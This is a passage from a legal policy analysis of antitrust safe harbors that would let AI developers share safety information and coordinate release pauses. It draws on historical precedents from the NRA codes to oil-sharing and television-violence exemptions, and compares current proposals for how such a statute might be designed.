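The Supreme Court ended the program in *Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* (1935). It unanimously threw out the convictions of the Schechter brothers, who ran slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, for violating the live poultry code. Congress had let the president turn industry drafts into law with almost no guidance about what they should achieve, and the Court held that Congress could not give away its lawmaking power like this. It also held that Congress's power over interstate commerce did not cover the brothers' local sales.

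*Schechter* is less of a threat to an exemption for voluntary pacing agreements than to a federal law requiring every developer to follow whatever safety code the industry wrote, because the exemption would not force anyone to obey. The Court has since accepted arrangements in which a private body makes recommendations and an agency decides, most recently in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

Economists disagree about whether the codes prolonged the Depression. In *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression*, Cole and Ohanian (2004) note that the recovery was very weak and that real wages in several sectors rose well above trend. They blame both on policies that let industries collude while paying higher wages. Other economists credit the New Deal with speeding up the recovery.

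The evidence about collusion is more useful. Alexander (1994), in *The Impact of the National Industrial Recovery Act on Cartel Formation*, looked for the level of concentration (roughly, the largest firms' share of an industry) at which the gains from a cartel exceed the cost of running one. In 1933 the level was 60%. She could find no such level in 1935, which is consistent with the codes having lowered the cost of collusion for all industries. In 1937 she found one again, but it was only 38%. If she is right, some industries that had once been too fragmented to collude could still do so two years after the codes ended, perhaps because their members had learned how to work together.

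Officials who watch only profit margins can miss this kind of collusion. *Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (2014) used census data on individual macaroni factories and found no change in the gap between their prices and costs. But prices at different factories became more alike, changed less over time and followed costs less closely.

When the codes lost their force, some trade associations disbanded, some dropped the doubtful parts of their programs, and some carried on as before. The oil companies in *Socony-Vacuum* were among those that carried on. Sadd and colleagues report that the Justice Department brought 72 criminal and 58 civil cases against trade associations and their members between 1939 and 1943. Only eight went to trial, and the government won five. The cases may not all have grown out of the codes, but they followed an earlier pattern. Many industries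 had formed associations at the government's request during the First World War, and the government took a number of them to court in the 1920s.

### Certificates for war production

By April 1941 Jackson was Attorney General and the country was rearming. He wrote to two defense agencies to explain how companies could cooperate without being prosecuted. Hamilton reproduces the letter in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*. A committee of companies could collect information and make recommendations, but it could not set policy for its industry or pressure anyone to comply. If the agency wanted companies to act, it had to clear the general plan with the Justice Department and then send each company a written request.

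Officials used this procedure to cut car production, restrict the use of tin and conserve silk. As in the 90-day case, competitors gave up sales of ordinary products for a public purpose, but here an official decided what each company should give up.

Jackson promised not to prosecute companies that followed such requests in good faith, though he kept the right to ask a court to stop them. His promise could not bind customers or competitors. Congress addressed this in June 1942, in a law on small business. If the chairman of the War Production Board certified that an act "or the omission to do any act" was necessary for the war, nobody could bring a criminal or civil case over it under the federal antitrust laws. The law did not mention state antitrust laws. The word "omission" would have suited developers who wanted to withhold a model.

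*Antitrust Laws in National Emergency* (Abrams, 1952) points out that under the wartime law the chairman had to consult the Attorney General but did not need his approval. Abrams worked in the Antitrust Division, which gained a stronger role in 1950, when the Defense Production Act required the Attorney General's approval. The wartime law relied more on publicity, requiring the Attorney General to publish every certificate and report to Congress at least every 120 days.

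Companies also knew how their protection would end. The chairman could withdraw a certificate only for future conduct, and past conduct remained protected after the law expired. Congress repealed the law on July 25, 1947, and let existing certificates run for up to six more months, according to the U.S. Code (2011). Companies therefore had time to wind down their arrangements, unlike the members of the NRA codes.

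The war also produced some 652 industry advisory committees, which helped officials write price regulations. Sadd and colleagues found that wartime controls did not seem to lead to the kind of antitrust cases that followed the NRA. This is encouraging, but prosecutors had other reasons to hold back. In March 1942, the War, Navy and Justice Departments agreed to postpone antitrust cases that interfered with war production.

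Official supervision seems to have worked less well during the Korean War. In October 1950 the Justice Department told agencies that a full-time official must call and chair every meeting of an industry committee, that the government must set the agenda, and that the committee could only advise. Within five months companies were complaining that some committees had met without a government chairman, that industry had written the agendas, and that committees were making decisions themselves. In September 1951 the department sent agencies a list of eighteen improper practices that had come out in congressional hearings.

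Abrams also describes two 1951 agreements that bear on whether the Defense Production Act can support a pause. Most agreements under the Act have aimed to increase supply, but these restricted it. Boston newspapers limited the copies they sent to newsstands, to avoid wasting paper on unsold ones. Banks agreed to lend only for defense or essential civilian needs, and a bank unsure about a loan could ask a committee for advice but was free to ignore it. Developers could cite both agreements as precedents for a joint limit on output, though modest ones, because Congress has since rewritten the relevant section and no court appears to have ruled on either agreement.

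### The oil companies and their observers

After the oil embargo of 1973–74, oil-importing countries created the International Energy Agency (IEA) and promised to share oil in an emergency. By 1977 the program had 19 signatories, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. But the governments depended on private companies, which had the tankers and knew where the oil was. If those companies told each other what oil they held and decided who would supply which country, they would be acting much like a cartel.

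Congress therefore gave American oil companies a defense against antitrust suits in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975. Congress's detailed rules for the companies' meetings are the best working model of supervision among these programs. The U.S. Code requires a full-time federal employee to call and chair each meeting. The Attorney General, the FTC and committees of Congress receive notice and an agenda. The public does too, except when the companies are carrying out an agreement during an international supply emergency. Consumers and other oil companies may attend.

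The law also requires a full record of each meeting, with a transcript where practicable, and a record of what participants tell each other between meetings. Without the second record, companies could behave properly in front of an official and then collude in private. The Attorney General and the FTC must also monitor how the companies carry out the agreement.

Meetings of the IEA's own bodies are exempt from the rules requiring public access and a federal chair, because the United States cannot insist on running an international organization's meetings and companies may have to discuss confidential supplies there. Officials still observe, and the Energy Department's notices for meetings of the companies' advisory board typically allow staff from the Energy, Justice and State Departments and the FTC to attend.

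The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions* (2011) limits the defense to what the international program requires. A company that used an IEA meeting to discuss ordinary sales would have no protection for that discussion, even if an official were in the room.

The companies' foreign business caused problems. More than twelve years after Congress passed the law, the Justice Department and the FTC were trying to widen the companies' antitrust and contract defenses, according to GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988). Other countries were also blocking information that American officials needed to review deals with the companies' foreign affiliates. AI developers have laboratories and data centers abroad, so an American supervisor could face the same obstacle.

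The emergency plans also changed, so in 1998 Congress amended the defense to fit the IEA's newer measures. The Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) announced that the Justice Department would revise the companies' agreement to match. The oil industry could wait for these updates, but an AI statute that described one particular danger test might be out of date within a year.

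The IEA never activated its system for allocating oil among countries in its first two decades, although governments and companies rehearsed it. The oil companies' experience is therefore good evidence about how to run meetings between rivals, but weaker evidence about whether officials could review many urgent decisions that cost companies money.

### Limiting violence on television

In 1990 Congress let competitors agree on standards for their products without an official supervising them. American broadcasters had once shared a code for programs and advertising, but the Justice Department sued over its advertising rules in 1979, and the industry abandoned the whole code a few years later. When members of Congress asked the networks to reduce violence on television, the networks could answer that antitrust law made it risky to discuss this together.

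The Television Program Improvement Act removed that excuse by exempting joint discussions and agreements from antitrust law if they were limited to "developing and disseminating voluntary guidelines" on violence in television programs. The U.S. Code's *Television program improvement* shows that the exemption covered networks, producers and the main trade associations. It applied to the federal antitrust laws and the FTC's power over unfair competition, but the Act's definition of antitrust laws did not include state laws.

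Under this wording, three networks could agree that a certain kind of scene was unacceptable and publish that view. If they also promised each other to cancel any program that contained such a scene, a plaintiff could argue that they had gone beyond writing and distributing guidelines. The networks could reply that the law mentioned joint "action," but that action still had to be limited to developing and disseminating guidelines.

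The exemption did not cover boycotts. If the networks had agreed to stop buying from a producer who ignored the guidelines, they would have had no protection, however violent the programs were. Each network could still have refused the programs on its own.

Congress also limited the exemption to what companies did in the three years from December 1, 1990. ABC, CBS and NBC did not publish joint standards until December 1992. The standards rejected gratuitous or excessive violence and advised against glamorizing violence or presenting it as an acceptable way to settle conflicts. In June 1993 the networks agreed to broadcast warnings to parents before violent programs.

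The Association of Independent Television Stations (INTV) adopted its own guidelines and warnings the same month. INTV (1993) wrote to the head of the Antitrust Division on November 18, less than two weeks before the exemption expired. The Department of Justice noted in its reply that INTV had no direct control over its members' programs and that, according to INTV, each station made its own choices. Those facts would have helped INTV even without an exemption, because they made the guidelines look like advice.

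The law worked as designed, in that the companies met and produced guidelines before the deadline. It is much harder to tell whether viewers saw less violence as a result, because each network decided how to apply vague words like "gratuitous." Congress was evidently not satisfied, and in 1996 it required new television sets to include a chip that lets parents block programs by rating. Some members also wanted to revive the exemption, and one of them introduced the *Television Improvement Act of 1997* (U.S. Congress, 1997), which did not become law.

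An AI version of the 1990 law would protect developers while they wrote a shared test and recommended that any model that failed it be withheld for 90 days. It probably would not protect a promise to withhold the model. If the exemption expired during a pause, each developer would have to decide on its own whether to continue, because the 1990 law did not protect conduct after that date, even under an agreement made earlier.

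### Meetings about drugs and vaccines

The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 treats discussions between companies separately from agreements between them. The government wanted companies to develop drugs, vaccines and other countermeasures against pandemics and biological attacks. These products may have no ordinary customers, so companies might need to discuss who should make what.

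The U.S. Code's *Collaboration and coordination* allows the Secretary of Health and Human Services to hold meetings with developers, in coordination with the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The health secretary chairs the meetings, and the Attorney General and the FTC chair may attend. The government keeps a full transcript and cannot force a company to reveal confidential commercial information, according to *The Public Health and Welfare*, PolicyRisk's summary of the law.

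Under the U.S. Code's *Collaboration and Coordination*, taking part in a meeting does not violate antitrust law, but this protection does not extend to "any agreement or conduct that results" from the meeting. The Secretary must send any written agreement to the Attorney General and the FTC chair, with an explanation of why the companies need to cooperate. The Attorney General then consults the FTC chair and decides whether to exempt the agreement, normally within 15 business days.

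Three weeks is much less time than the process took for the nuclear consortium under the Defense Production Act, and this procedure would suit developers who do not yet know whether they need a joint pause. They could describe a dangerous capability to each other with officials present and ask for an exemption only if separate decisions looked inadequate. The risk arises between the meeting and the approval. If three developers left the meeting expecting each other to hold back a model, and all of them did, a plaintiff could argue that this conduct resulted from the meeting.

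The deadline is also limited evidence that officials could review AI safety agreements as quickly. No widely reported agreement seems to have received an exemption under this law, and in 2020 the government instead used the Defense Production Act for its agreement on medical supplies. Three weeks is probably enough for an Attorney General to approve a plan to share vaccine data, but judging whether a model is dangerous enough to justify a joint delay may take longer, unless officials have already tested the model.

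### The carmakers' pollution controls

American carmakers began working together on exhaust pollution in the 1950s, and in 1955 they agreed to share patents on control devices. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the federal government encouraged them to cooperate. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, claiming that they had used this cooperation to delay the devices since at least 1953.

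The government argued that a company will hurry to invent a better device if it expects the device to help it sell more cars, and that the carmakers had agreed to remove this incentive. The complaint also accused them of agreeing on when to install devices. In 1964, for example, they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models, but after the state approved devices made by outside companies, they fitted them to the 1966 models.

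The carmakers settled after eight months of negotiation. vLex's *United States v. Automobile* reproduces the opinion of the judge, who invited California, Los Angeles and others to comment before he approved the settlement. The companies admitted nothing and paid no fine. The Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982) summarizes the terms, which barred the companies from sharing confidential information about their emission controls or conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards.

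Companies may normally lobby together, so banning the carmakers from doing so was unusually strict. The ban made sense under the government's theory of the case, because if every carmaker gives regulators the same estimate of what is possible, they have nobody to tell them when that estimate is wrong.

The carmakers settled the government's case before any testimony, so the government never proved the alleged delay at trial, and private plaintiffs could not use the settlement as prima facie evidence. Those plaintiffs fared badly. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), they conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay in developing the devices. The judge thought they were bringing a pollution complaint into court "through the guise of an antitrust violation." The carmakers' case is therefore a warning about what unsupervised cooperation can hide and how little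 an outsider may be able to prove years later.

The carmakers' case contrasts with that of the oil companies, although the government encouraged cooperation in both industries. An official who had attended the carmakers' meetings and read their messages might have learned in 1964 that the 1966 models were a realistic target. The official might also have needed an engineer to judge the carmakers' claims.

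### How far the comparisons hold for AI

The history supports putting officials in charge of decisions and keeping records of what rivals tell each other, but AI lacks some of the conditions that made past supervision work.

Oil supply is fairly easy to measure. The IEA's members agreed in advance that a loss of 7% of normal supply could trigger sharing, and officials could check shipments against that figure. In the 90-day case, a dangerous-capability test is meant to serve as the trigger. But experts may disagree about what a failed test means, and developers can change how a model performs by changing the tools they give it. The supervisor would need to run tests itself, which is harder than checking oil shipments.

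AI safety meetings would also be harder to open to outsiders. Consumers and rival oil companies could attend many of the oil meetings, which made it harder to hide a commercial bargain. A meeting about how a model helps someone build a weapon has to be closed. Outsiders could see the agenda at most, so the Justice Department and the FTC would have to do more of the monitoring.

Officials can follow three companies more closely than the NRA could follow hundreds of industries, but the small number of leading AI developers also makes collusion easier. Alexander's results suggest that the codes mattered most in industries that had been too fragmented to form a cartel. The leading AI developers may already be few enough to form one, and regular meetings would teach them more about each other's plans. They would keep that knowledge after an exemption expired, as the trade associations did in 1935.

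Wartime carmakers gave up civilian customers but could fill their factories with military orders. A developer in the 90-day case would have nothing similar to replace the business lost by withholding a model, but its older models would face less competition while its rivals' new ones were also on hold. Developers would therefore have a reason to let a pause run longer than safety requires, and in that respect they resemble the firms covered by the NRA codes more than the wartime manufacturers.

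Television networks could replace a violent program with a milder one, so viewers lost little under their guidelines. An AI model withheld under a safety agreement may have no substitute, so a hospital that needed its abilities would have to wait. In the meantime, a developer outside the agreement, perhaps in China, might supply something similar. The oil companies, by contrast, worked within a program that most of the large importing countries had joined.

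The Justice Department accused the carmakers of holding back equipment that protected the public, whereas a pacing agreement holds back a product that may endanger the public. But AI developers need new safeguards as well as new models, so they could also do what the carmakers were accused of, for example by agreeing that none of them would install a better safeguard until all of them could.

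## Choosing the terms of a statutory safe harbor

No statute defined how far the carmakers could cooperate. Congress could write one for AI developers and decide how much protection to give them. A mistake in the terms could leave developers exposed to liability or their customers without a remedy. Congress could also offer less than a full exemption, as it has already done for research ventures.

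### The research statute as a middle option

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act dates from 1984, when its supporters argued that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to organizations that write technical standards in 2004. The Act leaves joint ventures subject to antitrust law but reduces their legal risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and that its members can limit their liability to actual damages. They may also recover their legal fees if they win.

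Members limit the damages they could owe by notifying the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. The government then publishes their names and a general description of the venture in the Federal Register, but nobody has to approve the agreement.

Single damages would greatly reduce what the developers owe in the 90-day case. In the earlier calculation, the subscribers lost $30 million, which trebling raised to $90 million. Under the Act's rule, the developers would owe $30 million, plus interest and the plaintiffs' legal fees. The reduction would be proportionally larger for a developer that refused to settle. If its two partners had settled for $10 million each, it would owe $10 million after losing at trial, compared with $70 million under the ordinary rule.

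But the Act does not cover the 90-day case, so the figure remains $90 million under current law. Its definition of a joint venture excludes any agreement "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" the marketing, distribution or provision of a member's products, so it excludes a promise to withhold a finished model. Another exclusion covers most restrictions on the members' other research, so a promise to pause training would probably be excluded too. Filing a notice would not help, because a notice limits damages only for conduct that the Act covers.

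The shared test could qualify by itself. Felstead thinks the Act would probably protect developers who jointly design tests or exchange technical benchmarks. However, the rule-of-reason provision protects people making or performing a contract, which might exclude two engineers who call each other about a new jailbreak. Just Security similarly argues that formal contracts often don't suit research that moves this fast.

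Felstead also wonders whether a mutual auditor could count as a standards organization, which the Act protects too. That status might help the auditor, but the 2004 amendments expressly exclude the companies that take part in such an organization.

Felstead proposes amending the Act. Congress would allow limits on output if companies agreed on them through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process and could show that the limits reduced a risk. Companies could set these limits only in response to specific triggers, such as a newly discovered vulnerability or dangerous capability. The 90-day case could then qualify for single damages.

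The amendment would need one more sentence, telling courts to treat a reduction in the specified danger as a benefit. Under the rule of reason, a judge weighs effects on competition, and the engineers' case suggests that the judge might give safety no weight. Without that sentence, the developers might avoid the per se rule and still lose after a longer trial.

### Conduct, risks and firms

An exemption limited to sharing information and testing models would do little harm to competition, but it would mostly protect conduct that is already lawful. Under a general exemption for "cooperation on AI safety", developers could connect almost any agreement to safety, and a court that reads exemptions narrowly might still decide that the phrase does not cover withholding a product. Congress would do better to list the acts it wants to protect, such as running a shared test, telling rivals about a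 failure and delaying a release.

The verbs in a safe harbor affect which conduct it protects. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would have protected companies that "provide or exchange information or assistance" to coordinate a delay. A plaintiff could argue that this covered talking about a delay but not carrying it out. The Schiff–Banks bill, the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), also expressly covers agreements.

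Developers might also need restrictions other than a fixed delay. Just Security gives the example of releasing a powerful model only to trusted partners at first, so that Chinese companies cannot distill it. If several American companies have comparable models, this works only if they all do it. Developers might also want to agree to give the government more than 30 days with each new model. A statute that mentioned only delays might not cover limited releases. These can hurt competition differently from delays, because the trusted partners get a tool that their competitors have to wait for.

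Drafters must also decide which dangers justify the conduct. A short list, such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, is predictable but may leave out unforeseen dangers, while a broad list is easy to abuse. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* (2026) asks for protection that extends to "model drift and hallucinations," meaning unintended changes in a model's behavior and false statements that it presents as fact. That would be reasonable for exchanging information. But if the same list governed delays, developers could jointly hold back any model, because all models make mistakes.

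Congress could therefore use a broad list of dangers for sharing and a narrow one for delays. An agency could add new dangers to the narrow list by rule, after public comment. To exclude minor harms, the statute could use the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

Market-share limits usually determine which firms may take part. The International Center for Law & Economics' *ICLE Comments on DOJ/FTC Guidance on Business Collaborations* (2026) recommends a safe harbor for companies whose combined share is at most 20% of the market, or 25% for research. Companies with a combined share this small usually can't raise prices for long, because their customers would go elsewhere.

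A market-share limit is poorly suited to pacing agreements because it would protect the pauses that matter least. If three developers with a tenth of the market withhold their models, customers lose little, but anyone who wants a dangerous model can still get one from somebody else. The agreement protects the public only if it includes most of the companies that could build such a model, and an agreement that broad may also be powerful enough to hurt customers. If Congress wants pacing agreements to work, it has to let large companies join and find another way to control the agreements.

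Congress should also name the other participants, because a testing laboratory, an auditor or a cloud provider that enforces a limit on computing power could otherwise fall outside the exemption. The 2015 Act excludes foreign governments and the companies they control. Copying that exclusion would keep sensitive information from them, but it would also prevent a state-controlled foreign developer from joining a pause it was willing to observe.

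### Approval or notice

Requiring official approval before a delay begins protects customers best and gives a judge a decision to rely on. But approval can take so long that the danger arrives first. The nuclear consortium waited 241 days for its first plans of action. Requiring only notice avoids this wait, but officials may never read what they receive, as happened with the title insurers' fees.

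A combination could work better. Companies would file a notice and could start the delay immediately, but their protection would end after 15 business days unless an official confirmed it. Congress already uses that deadline for reviewing agreements about drugs and vaccines. If the official refused, each developer would again decide alone whether to delay. After those three weeks or so, subscribers would have lost about $7 million of the $30 million, on the earlier assumptions. Congress could let subscribers recover that amount, which would discourage developers from filing weak notices.

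The choice of official also matters because the Justice Department understands cartels but has little experience testing AI models, while the Commerce Department's testing center can test models but knows little about cartels. The June amendment required notice to the Attorney General and the FTC, which brings in a second competition agency but no technical one. It would make more sense for Commerce to decide whether the danger is real and for the Justice Department to decide whether a less restrictive agreement would be enough.

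Tom Wheeler and Blair Levin go further in Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, proposing that industry write safety standards under continuing government oversight. Their models are the bodies that regulate American stockbrokers and the reliability of the power grid, each of which answers to a federal agency. A permanent body could act faster than officials starting from nothing, but it would take time to build, and its members would meet frequently.

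### Proof and remedies

Requiring companies to prove that they qualify for the safe harbor gives them a reason to keep good records, and they already hold most of the evidence. But a condition about motive is hard to satisfy because a safety pause nearly always brings some commercial advantage, such as less competition for a developer's older models. One careless email about that advantage could keep the case going until trial.

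Placing the burden of proof on plaintiffs would end more cases early, but a customer can hardly prove what three companies said to each other in private. The statute could instead set objective conditions that the developers can prove from documents. They would have to show that the model failed an approved test, that an official confirmed the delay, and that they released the model on time. A plaintiff could still defeat the exemption with evidence of a hidden agreement, for example on prices.

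Congress can choose how much companies should pay if they break the conditions. Felstead quotes a May 2025 draft by the Law Reform Institute, an advocacy group, that would let the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop harmful conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect. An engineer could then warn a rival without exposing the company to damages. This suits information sharing, where the harm is usually small. If it also applied to agreed delays, developers who prolonged a pause for profit could keep the money they made before a judge stopped them.

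Single damages would compensate the subscribers for their losses. Treble damages should remain for companies that use a safety notice to hide a commercial agreement, because the risk of only having to return its gains would do little to deter a cartel.

Congress should also avoid making the protection depend on an official's later opinion. Under the June amendment, the exemption would not apply if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that companies were acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts." A new administration might reach that conclusion about an old agreement, and plaintiffs could then argue that the companies had never been protected. The wartime certificates avoided this problem because the government could withdraw them only for future conduct.

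### Transparency

Publishing every notice would let customers object, but it might also show attackers what a model can do and which software it can break. The U.S. House of Representatives' amendment directed officials to withhold the notices from the public, which protects dangerous details but also hides the agreement itself. A software company waiting for a new model would not know that three developers had agreed to hold it back, so it could not complain or look for another supplier.

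The research statute shows that a short public notice can disclose an agreement without revealing its technical content. For a pause, the notice could name the companies, the general type of danger and the date by which the pause will end. Officials and the relevant committees of Congress would receive the rest in confidence. Other developers would learn from the notice that a competitor is temporarily out of the market, but they would probably guess this soon anyway.

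### Smaller developers and open models

The statute could give small developers the right to join the agreement, or only to use its test so that customers trust their models, on the same terms as everyone else. Equal terms will not help much if the test costs millions of dollars, so the government should offer it free to companies below a certain size. Exempting small developers from the test would be cheaper, but a small company can also build a dangerous model, particularly by distilling a large one.

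Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, have a different problem. According to Just Security, a company that keeps control of its model can add monitors that block dangerous requests. A downloaded model runs without those monitors, and a user can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests. If the test includes each developer's safeguards, a closed model may pass while an open model with the same ability to attack a power company fails.

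The difference may be justified, because the open model is harder to control and nobody can recall it after release. But companies that sell closed models would profit from that judgment, so they shouldn't make it. An independent official should choose the test and give open-weight developers a chance to respond. The official could also require separate results for a model's abilities and its safeguards, so everyone can see why a model failed.

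### State law and sunset

If Congress exempts a pause only from federal antitrust law, subscribers can still sue under state law. The television exemption of 1990 had this gap. The research statute avoids it by also covering "any State law similar to the antitrust laws." A plaintiff might still try to present the same complaint as unfair competition or a breach of consumer law.

Congress could close that loophole by blocking any state claim that depends on the developers' having agreed to an approved delay, whatever the claim is called. Overriding every state law would also close it but would be too broad, because a patient injured by a chatbot might lose a claim unrelated to competition. Even this narrower rule would take some power from state attorneys general, so the statute could let them object before officials confirm a delay.

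A sunset clause makes Congress reconsider the law. Without one, companies may keep using an exemption long after the danger has passed, and the habits they form under it can continue after it ends, as seems to have happened with the industry codes of the 1930s. But a sunset that comes too soon makes it hard to plan a lasting testing program. The 2015 Act's short extensions cause the same problem.

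Five years would be a reasonable compromise, since it gives developers time to build a program and matches the term the Defense Production Act sets for voluntary agreements. The statute should also cover pauses under way when it expires. If three developers began a 90-day pause 30 days before then, they should keep their protection for the remaining 60 days. Otherwise, all three might have to release their failed models when the statute expires.

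### The published proposals

Some published proposals would change the law, while others would only change federal enforcers' guidance. A 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Just Security, predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, cautious company lawyers would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file employees." A complicated exemption would not solve this, because a lawyer must be able to tell an engineer quickly whether to contact someone at another company. *Safety Haven* (Duus, 2024) is another early argument for protecting joint safety research.

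Felstead offers Congress the most options. Besides an amendment to the research statute, Felstead suggested in March 2026 that Congress add an AI provision to the 2015 Act or write a new exemption modeled on it. Meanwhile, developers could ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan. Felstead had noted in 2025 that the Department might decline to say whether it would sue, which could leave developers more worried than before they asked.

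The August 2026 article in Just Security supports using one statute, the Schiff–Banks bill, for both sharing and delays. Its argument for including delays is stronger than Felstead's in one respect, because it takes into account that public safety justifications do badly under the rule of reason. An exemption avoids that problem, whereas the research statute would still subject the developers to the rule of reason.

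The federal inquiry into collaborations among competitors produced more ideas. On February 23, 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked the public what should replace the guidelines they had withdrawn in 2024. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment* (2026) says the agencies were considering new guidance based on the old guidelines. They later moved the comment deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to the Department of Justice's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026). By August they had issued no guidance on AI security.

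Several submissions asked the agencies to restore numerical limits, which show how badly ordinary safe harbors fit AI. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from a technology policy institute, would bring back an old rule for exchanging data. The rule required a third party to collect the data, the data to be more than three months old, and at least five companies to contribute to each statistic. The three developers in the 90-day case could not meet the five-company minimum, and a three-month-old warning about a jailbreak would be almost useless.

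Other submissions dealt with AI more directly. The Mercatus Center's, written by former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott, lists safety testing among four kinds of cooperation that the agencies should normally judge under the rule of reason and sometimes presume lawful. But Abbott would deny a safe harbor to "naked agreements" on output, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes that passage with approval. Under this proposal, developers could run a joint test but might lose their protection if they promised to withhold the models that fail.

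The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz proposed the strictest terms for large companies. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) supports safe harbors for evaluating models and sharing information about misuse, but not for firms with market power in highly concentrated industries. Andreessen Horowitz backs startups, so it has a financial interest in that exclusion, though this doesn't make its concern wrong.

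| Proposal | Scope | Supervisor | Remedy | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research statute as it stands | Joint research, testing and production, without limits on members' own products | Justice Department and FTC receive notice | Single damages | None |
| Felstead's amendment to it | Adds pauses tied to specific dangers | A reviewable process, with no reviewer named | Single damages | Time limit on each pause, none on the law |
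| Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft | Sharing information and help on risks from frontier models | Justice Department and FTC can go to court | Injunctions | None in the quoted provision |
| Just Security's preferred bill | Sharing, help and coordinated delays for listed risks | Justice Department receives notice of delays | Injunctions, and ordinary damages outside the exemption | None |
| Competitive Enterprise Institute's guidance | Cooperation on AI safety and security | Justice Department and FTC | Private suits unaffected | None |
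| International Center for Law & Economics' guidance | Ventures below 20% or 25% of the market | Justice Department and FTC | Private suits unaffected | Two years' grace after a venture outgrows the limit |

None of the statutory proposals in the table includes a sunset clause for the law as a whole. That is surprising given how quickly AI changes, and Congress could add one in a single sentence.

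### The 2007 criteria

In 2007, the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had set up to review the antitrust laws, advised Congress to grant new exemptions rarely. It said supporters should first show that the conduct could otherwise lead to antitrust liability, that it serves a specific goal worth more to society than the lost competition, and that no less restrictive measure would achieve that goal. Even then, Congress should consider limited protection, such as single rather than triple damages, and set an expiry date. The FTC should report on the exemption before any vote to renew it.

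Under these criteria, ordinary sharing of safety information is a weak candidate for an exemption, although it is the least controversial part of every proposal. If officials are right that the law already allows it, it needs no exemption, and clear guidance might be enough. The best argument for an exemption is that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs, so lawyers will keep stopping engineers from sharing useful warnings. That argument is fair, but it depends more on fear of liability than on actual liability.

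Pacing agreements easily meet the first condition, because the risk of liability is real. Whether their benefits exceed their cost depends on the danger. Suppose a 90-day delay costs subscribers $30 million and might prevent a cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage. The delay is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of the attack by at least three percentage points. For a danger that could kill thousands of people, a much smaller reduction would be enough. The calculation leaves out customers other than subscribers, including a hospital that needed the new model, so the actual threshold would be higher.

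Foreign competition limits how long a pause stays useful. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that capabilities similar to those of American models now emerge abroad within four to six months, according to Just Security. A 90-day delay would use up half to three quarters of that time. It could still give power companies a chance to repair their systems, and it might slow foreign developers that rely on distillation. A year-long delay would be much harder to defend, because a similar model would probably appear elsewhere before it ended.

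The condition about less restrictive measures is the hardest for developers to meet, because a federal law ordering each company to hold back dangerous models would bind all of them without any agreement between rivals. Until Congress passes such a law, an exemption may be the best available substitute. Congress could therefore set the sunset so that protection for joint delays ends after five years or when a federal mandate takes effect, whichever comes first.

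### Whether the safeguards would prevent entrenchment

Ferguson's worry about "moat digging" applies to any exemption that the largest developers can use. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a summary of the Schiff–Banks bill by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, lists both Google and the advocacy group Encode AI as supporters. Who supports a proposal matters less than the safeguards in its text, and each of those safeguards has a weakness.

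Open membership lets a newcomer see the test and take part in decisions about it. Critics can object that a startup that joins must also withhold its models, and that a 90-day delay could bankrupt a company with only one product. Membership therefore has to be voluntary, and a company should be able to use the test without promising to delay any release.

Membership is not really voluntary if outsiders cannot do business. The members might ask cloud providers not to rent computers to a developer that stays out, so the statute should exclude boycotts from the exemption. A bank could still decide on its own to buy only models that have passed the test. Such decisions could favor the large developers, which is another reason to make the test cheap and to keep those developers from writing it alone.

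Internal barriers can keep commercial staff from seeing what a company learns about its rivals. Under such a barrier, engineers who examine a competitor's failed model would not work on product plans for some months afterwards. A large developer can spare those engineers more easily than a startup can, and they would still remember what they saw. Reporting only a pass or a fail to the other companies is simpler and reveals less.

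An independent supervisor can reject a standard that only the largest companies could meet. But officials may depend on those companies for technical advice, or hope to work for them later. Hearing from smaller developers before each decision would help, as would temporarily barring departing officials from joining a company they supervised.

Congress could also keep treble damages for competitors that the members deliberately shut out, even if it limited the members' customers to single damages. The large developers would then face the largest damages for the conduct that worries critics most. A rival might bring a weak case to obtain the developers' secrets or delay their work, but judges can restrict access to sensitive documents and dismiss claims with no factual basis.

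### Foreign authorities

An American statute does not bind foreign competition authorities. If the three developers withheld a model worldwide, European customers would lose access too, and the European Commission could investigate the developers even if Congress had exempted their agreement. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual sales.

The European Union exempts some joint research agreements, with a 25% limit that the International Center for Law & Economics wants American agencies to copy. The current version of the exemption took effect in July 2023. It would not protect the 90-day pause even if the developers were small, because it generally excludes agreements to limit output or sales. The developers would have to show that the pause met European law's general conditions for a beneficial agreement, including that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.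 Felstead names Australia's procedure for exempting whole classes of agreements as another possibility for later study.

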